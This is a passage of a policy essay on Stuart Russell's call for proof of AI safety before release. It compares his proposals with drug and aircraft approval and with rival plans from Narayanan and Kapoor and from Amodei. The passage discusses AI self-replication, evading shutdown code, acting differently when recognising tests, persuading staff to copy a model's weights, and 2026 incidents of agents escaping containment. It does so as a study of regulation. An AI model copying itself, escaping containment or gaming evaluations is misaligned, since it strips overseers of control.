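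Laboratory work and trials take up most of those 12 to 15 years, and a careful company would do some of that work anyway. But there is evidence for the claim about deaths. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the agency later withdrew. However, Carpenter and two colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often than others.

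Those figures cover mistakes that a regulator can correct. A bad drug harms the people who take it until the FDA withdraws it, whereas Russell is worried about an AI mistake that nobody survives to correct. The drug evidence is a good reason to decide quickly about AI models whose worst failures are limited, but it is little help in deciding about models whose failures could be far worse.

The other complaint is that approval favours large firms. Marcus himself warned at the hearing in May 2023 that a few big companies could dominate their regulator and use its rules to shut out smaller rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this concentration is also a safety risk, because if thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A rule for frontier models alone would spare most small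 companies, which cannot afford to train one. It would burden developers that publish their models' parameters most, because they cannot control the models after release.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can pay hospitals and power grid operators to find and repair security flaws. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing gains little time, because models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and that enforcing it would require increasing control over what people may publish.

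They admit that the US government has been slow to fund resilience, and that some of the measures they favour, such as making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. DNA screening is also much more useful against a terrorist with a chatbot than against a system that its developer can no longer stop.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees that restrictions cannot hold for long, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop in a couple of years. But she wants governments to use that time to build defences. An approval rule could support this work by giving them more time.

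Russell denies that safety and innovation conflict. He said in January 2026 that deregulation had lost the US its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus, after the 737 Max crashes. He also pointed to early household electricity, when faulty equipment caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products, and he thinks electricity would have spread much more slowly without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call regulation versus innovation a "false tradeoff", though they oppose licensing.

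Both of Russell's examples show that accidents can cost an industry more than precautions do, but they do not show that precautions are free, and Russell concedes this with his "so be it." Underwriters Laboratories was a private body, so it is a better precedent for independent certification than for a government veto.

### Whether frontier AI is as dangerous

No AI accident so far has done harm close to that of thalidomide or Chernobyl, so premise 2 rests on forecasts. The 2025 interview in which Russell derived his limit gives three company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that hardly anyone would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from an aircraft, a medicine or a reactor.

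Russell concluded in the interview that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That implies a yearly risk of about one in 1,000, or roughly a 10% chance spread evenly over a century. Even if the company heads have overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, AI would still be about 100 times over his limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such numbers mean anything. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations settled the question. They also expect organisations to notice bad behaviour early. For example, an organisation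 would switch off a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, long before putting it in charge of anything important.

The incidents of 2026 count against this last point, because two of the most expert companies in the world failed to contain their own agents, and one took seven months to discover a break-in. The incidents do not show that extinction is likely. METR's reviewers, who take the danger seriously, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for those models, but more plausible for their successors if abilities keep growing faster than safeguards.

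Russell's argument needs only a weaker version of premise 2, however. Most drugs that companies submit to the FDA are not poisons, but the law requires every company to supply evidence because nobody can tell in advance which ones are. A serious possibility of great harm would justify the same requirement for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Everybody agrees that some drugs are poisonous, but people disagree about whether an AI model could end humanity.

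### Demanding what nobody can yet do

Governments have sometimes set requirements that companies could not yet meet, and got most of what they asked for. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by about 90% within five or six years, although no carmaker had the technology. The companies protested and won extra time, but they began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975. By the early 1980s new cars met the original limits for two of the three pollutants. Russell expects the threat of lost sales to push AI companies in the same way.

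But the carmakers could keep selling new cars while they looked for a solution. If developers had to prove that they met a one in 100 million limit before release, they could release no new frontier models until somebody invented a different way to build them, which might take decades. That delay is reasonable if Russell is right about the danger, but very hard to justify if Narayanan and Kapoor are. So for the strictest version of his rule, premise 4 depends on premise 2. For narrower demands that a developer can already test, such as showing that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, premise 4 holds under much weaker assumptions about the danger.

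## Proposals for proof of safety before release

In his two Senate papers of 2023, Russell proposed rules ranging from permits that any government could issue now to computer chips that nobody has built yet. Some of the proposals resemble food safety rules, some resemble drug approval, and the most original resemble neither.

### From a license to a lock in the chip

Russell put licensing first, because a regulator cannot supervise companies and systems that it doesn't know about. Licensing the provider resembles food regulation, which requires a sandwich shop to have a permit. Food factories and drug makers must both register with the FDA. Russell would also require registration of hardware and possibly of large training runs. Registering a training run is closer to drug law, under which the FDA learns of a trial before any volunteer takes the drug.

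Russell wanted a new federal agency to run this system, mainly because AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, needed a whole new section for large language models, which its drafters had not foreseen. An agency that can write its own rules would not need a new law each time. It would also bring AI experts into government and give other countries one body to negotiate with.

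The agency would enforce red lines, meaning behaviours that no AI system may show. Russell's list includes self-replication, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and, from December 2023, divulging classified information that matters to national security. Four days before his July testimony, the main AI companies had made a voluntary pledge that named several unacceptable behaviours, but he pointed out that they promised only to "give significant attention" to those behaviours. Under his rule, a system that crossed a red line would be recalled, and its provider might be fined.

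This works like a food rule. Since 1994, American companies have not been allowed to sell raw ground beef that contains any detectable amount of the dangerous *E. coli* strain O157:H7. They do not need approval for each batch, but they must get rid of a contaminated one. The FDA can also order food recalls, but it has no general power to order recalls of medicines. Drug makers nearly always withdraw a dangerous product themselves because, as *Certified Safe* notes, continuing to sell it would do too much damage to their finances and reputation. In his December paper, however, Russell also asked developers to prove in advance that their systems would not cross the red lines, which amounts to drug-style approval for a short list of harms.

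A recall works only if someone can reach every copy of the product, so Russell wanted providers to build in a reliable mechanism for shutting down a system, all its copies and any active software derived from it. Providers would use this mechanism when they detect something like self-replication. He took the idea from guidelines the Center for AI and Digital Policy developed in 2018. Food and drug laws have no equivalent, since food and drugs cannot be shut down remotely.

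Russell's December paper proposes that every copy of a model that anyone can download should have to register itself and contain code that lets the regulator shut it down. A person who has the whole program can delete that code, which is a clear weakness in the proposal. Russell had already told the Senate in July that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible".

Russell proposed using hardware to enforce safety rules, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. At first, a computer might just check a program for an authorised developer's digital signature, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated safety rule. The computer would check the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and refuse to run the program if any step failed. The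 computer scientist George Necula described this method, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. If someone removed the shutdown code from such a program, the proof would no longer match the program and the computer would not run it.

Russell described this as a switch to machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". Drug law also bars products until they are shown to be safe, but here a chip would do the checking instead of an FDA reviewer. Russell saw an advantage in not needing a licensing authority to vouch for the program. Somebody would still have to decide what the proof must show. Necula's proofs covered properties such as which parts of a computer's memory a program may touch, and nobody knows how to state "will not escape human control" so precisely. Existing chips would also still run any program. Russell admitted that the switch would be "a huge lift", and suggested that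 software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines.

### What a developer would have to show about self-replication

Self-replication is one of the clearer red lines, but a regulator would still have to define it. Developers copy their models onto thousands of machines, and an AI agent may have good reason to start more copies of itself to split up a task. A workable safety criterion might be that a model never starts a copy of itself on a computer unless an authorised person has asked for one there.

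To break the rule against copying itself, a model has to get hold of its own parameters, find a powerful enough computer, start the copy and keep it running. The developer could try to show that the model can't do one of these steps. Testers would put it in a sealed environment, instruct it to copy itself and see where it failed. Britain's AI Security Institute built a set of tests like this, called RepliBench, in 2025. The best models then could already rent computers and copy parameters past simple protections, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Evidence that models can't copy themselves gets weaker as they improve.

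A model that can copy itself may never try to. To test this, the developer could put it in 10,000 realistic situations where copying itself would help with its task. If it never tried, the calculation used for clinical trials gives 95% confidence that it would try in fewer than about three in 10,000 such situations. But if customers put the model in similar situations a million times a day, that result would allow for up to 300 attempts a day. The model might also behave better in the tests because it recognised them as tests.

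Containment is stronger evidence because it works whatever the model tries to do. The developer can keep the parameters on servers that the model's agents cannot read, and limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with ten trillion parameters takes up about ten terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take 116 days, which gives staff plenty of time to notice. An inspector can check such a limit directly, as a health inspector checks a refrigerator. However, containment is useless once a developer has published the parameters, and one configuration error can undo it, as happened in the hacking tests that left Claude connected to the internet.

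In his December paper, Russell asks for proofs. Nobody can prove how a model with trillions of parameters will behave, but engineers could prove, for example, that the much smaller program carrying out its commands never opens the files containing the parameters. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the roughly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. A similar proof, combined with containment and tests, would make a good case to a regulator, though it would not cover a model that persuaded an employee to copy the files for it.

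If the model copied itself anyway, the developer would have to shut it down for every customer, because all copies have the same parameters and presumably the same fault. The developer might pay a fine, and it could not sell the model again until it had shown that the model would no longer copy itself. The escaped copy would be the hardest to shut down, because the shutdown mechanism has to work on a computer that the developer does not control, and a model that can copy itself may be able to leave the shutdown code behind. A chip that checks signatures would not stop an exact copy, because the copy has the developer's signature. The chip would also have to check that the particular computer was registered to run the model.

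A developer could satisfy the regulator on all of this and still have a dangerous model, since a model can help a customer design a virus without copying itself. Russell accepts this and calls red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### An agency for products that nobody designed in detail

In a 2019 article for *Wired*, Russell, his Berkeley colleague Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth called for drug-style trials of algorithms. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) considered what would have to change for an expert agency to regulate AI.

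Governments have long used agencies of this kind to regulate risky industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But the behaviour of a model built with deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, emerges unpredictably from its training. Judge and colleagues conclude that an agency cannot directly analyse such a system or audit it against a regulation. They still want an agency to contain the risks of today's opaque models and to support research into kinds of AI that developers can prove safe.

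They expect this to require a single authority over the whole field, licenses, compulsory disclosure of training data and modelling, formal verification (mathematical proof of how a system behaves) and the ability to step in quickly. An agency could start on most of these now, but not formal verification, because their own account of deep learning implies that today's large models could not pass it. Their scheme is more lenient toward current models than Russell's "so be it" position. Developers would have to disclose information, but until verification becomes possible, the agency would have to notice dangers and act on them, which puts much of the burden of proof on the regulator.

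### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start. It bases its procedure mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme applies to any model whose planned training would exceed a set amount of computation.

The developer first needs a training authorisation. To get one, it must describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow during training, and show that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training is then monitored. Meanwhile, the regulator writes a "certification basis", a list of requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. One requirement might be that the model cannot copy itself out of a secured network.

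The developer needs the regulator's approval before training the model and again before releasing it. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue afterwards. The regulator can also order a recall.

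*Certified Safe* warns that a developer might secretly use an unapproved model internally, falsify its test results, or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. The computation threshold may also miss dangerous models as methods improve. Within about two years, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

The scheme cannot simply begin, and *Certified Safe* lists what has to come first. Three tasks are urgent:

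- Agencies, companies and researchers must improve their methods of testing models.
- Policymakers must start to specify what makes a model ready for release.
- Researchers must find better ways to track and detect large uses of computing power.

Four more tasks must be complete by the time approval begins. Companies and agencies need ways to keep the cost of regulation down, and the government must protect whistleblowers better. Researchers must find a better way than computation alone to decide which AI systems need approval, and the regulator must guard the trade secrets it receives.

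The first condition is still far from being met. A regulator checking a developer's evidence against a certification basis would face the same difficulty that METR's reviewers had with Anthropic's evidence in October 2026.

*Certified Safe* also argues, too strongly, that any regulator with the power to force a recall is an approval regulator "in all but name". The European Commission has been able to recall frontier models since August 2026, but developers still release them without its agreement.

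### Slowing down or waiting for a certificate

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that companies slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

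Russell objected that Amodei's plan sets the speed first, in the hope that safety will keep up. InternetUA reported that he compared it to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping that this left enough time to finish the tests. Russell would instead set the required level of safety and let the release date depend on meeting it, as it does for an aircraft awaiting its certificate.

Amodei reasonably answers that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. But Russell's rule would also allow that research, since a developer could keep studying a model while waiting for a certificate.

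Russell noted that Amodei also wanted rules tied to capability. Under these rules, a model that reaches a certain level of ability must have certificates showing that it meets set safety criteria. Russell regarded this as much the same as his red lines, because the developer would have to prove safety first. Elsewhere in the September plan, the burden of proof is less clear, because the developer has to give evaluators access but the evaluators have to find the problems.

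The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, put the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

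Independent evaluators would periodically examine the companies and their models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let a model go on sale even if nobody understood its risks, because the government could block it only by showing a judge that disaster was imminent. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a drug off the market just because evidence of its safety is missing. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He has a point, since in June the administration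 had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's own models off the market without first persuading a judge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the bill.

Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework closer to drug approval, which would make licenses depend on testing before release. Their September 2025 bill would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme, though a company could take part without passing the tests. President Trump publicly opposed tighter regulation in September and called fears of an AI catastrophe fake, InternetUA reported.

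On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved closer to Russell in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause but set out principles for a much stronger law than the October draft. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. The government could use an administrative process to block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

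The burden of proof in this proposal resembles that in the American drug law of 1938. The company has to supply evidence, but the government apparently has to find an "unacceptable risk" before it can stop the model. Russell would require the government's agreement, as drug law has done since 1962. But Amodei's version would let the government act before a model is released, which is when some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

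Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

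Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects people to contest its decisions because the science of risk assessment is weak. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than block models that reach a certain ability without matching safeguards. His objection also applies to the capability rules that Russell and Amodei both favour. A regulator can enforce a limit on computing power by measuring how much a company uses, but it has to know whether a model is safe before certifying it.
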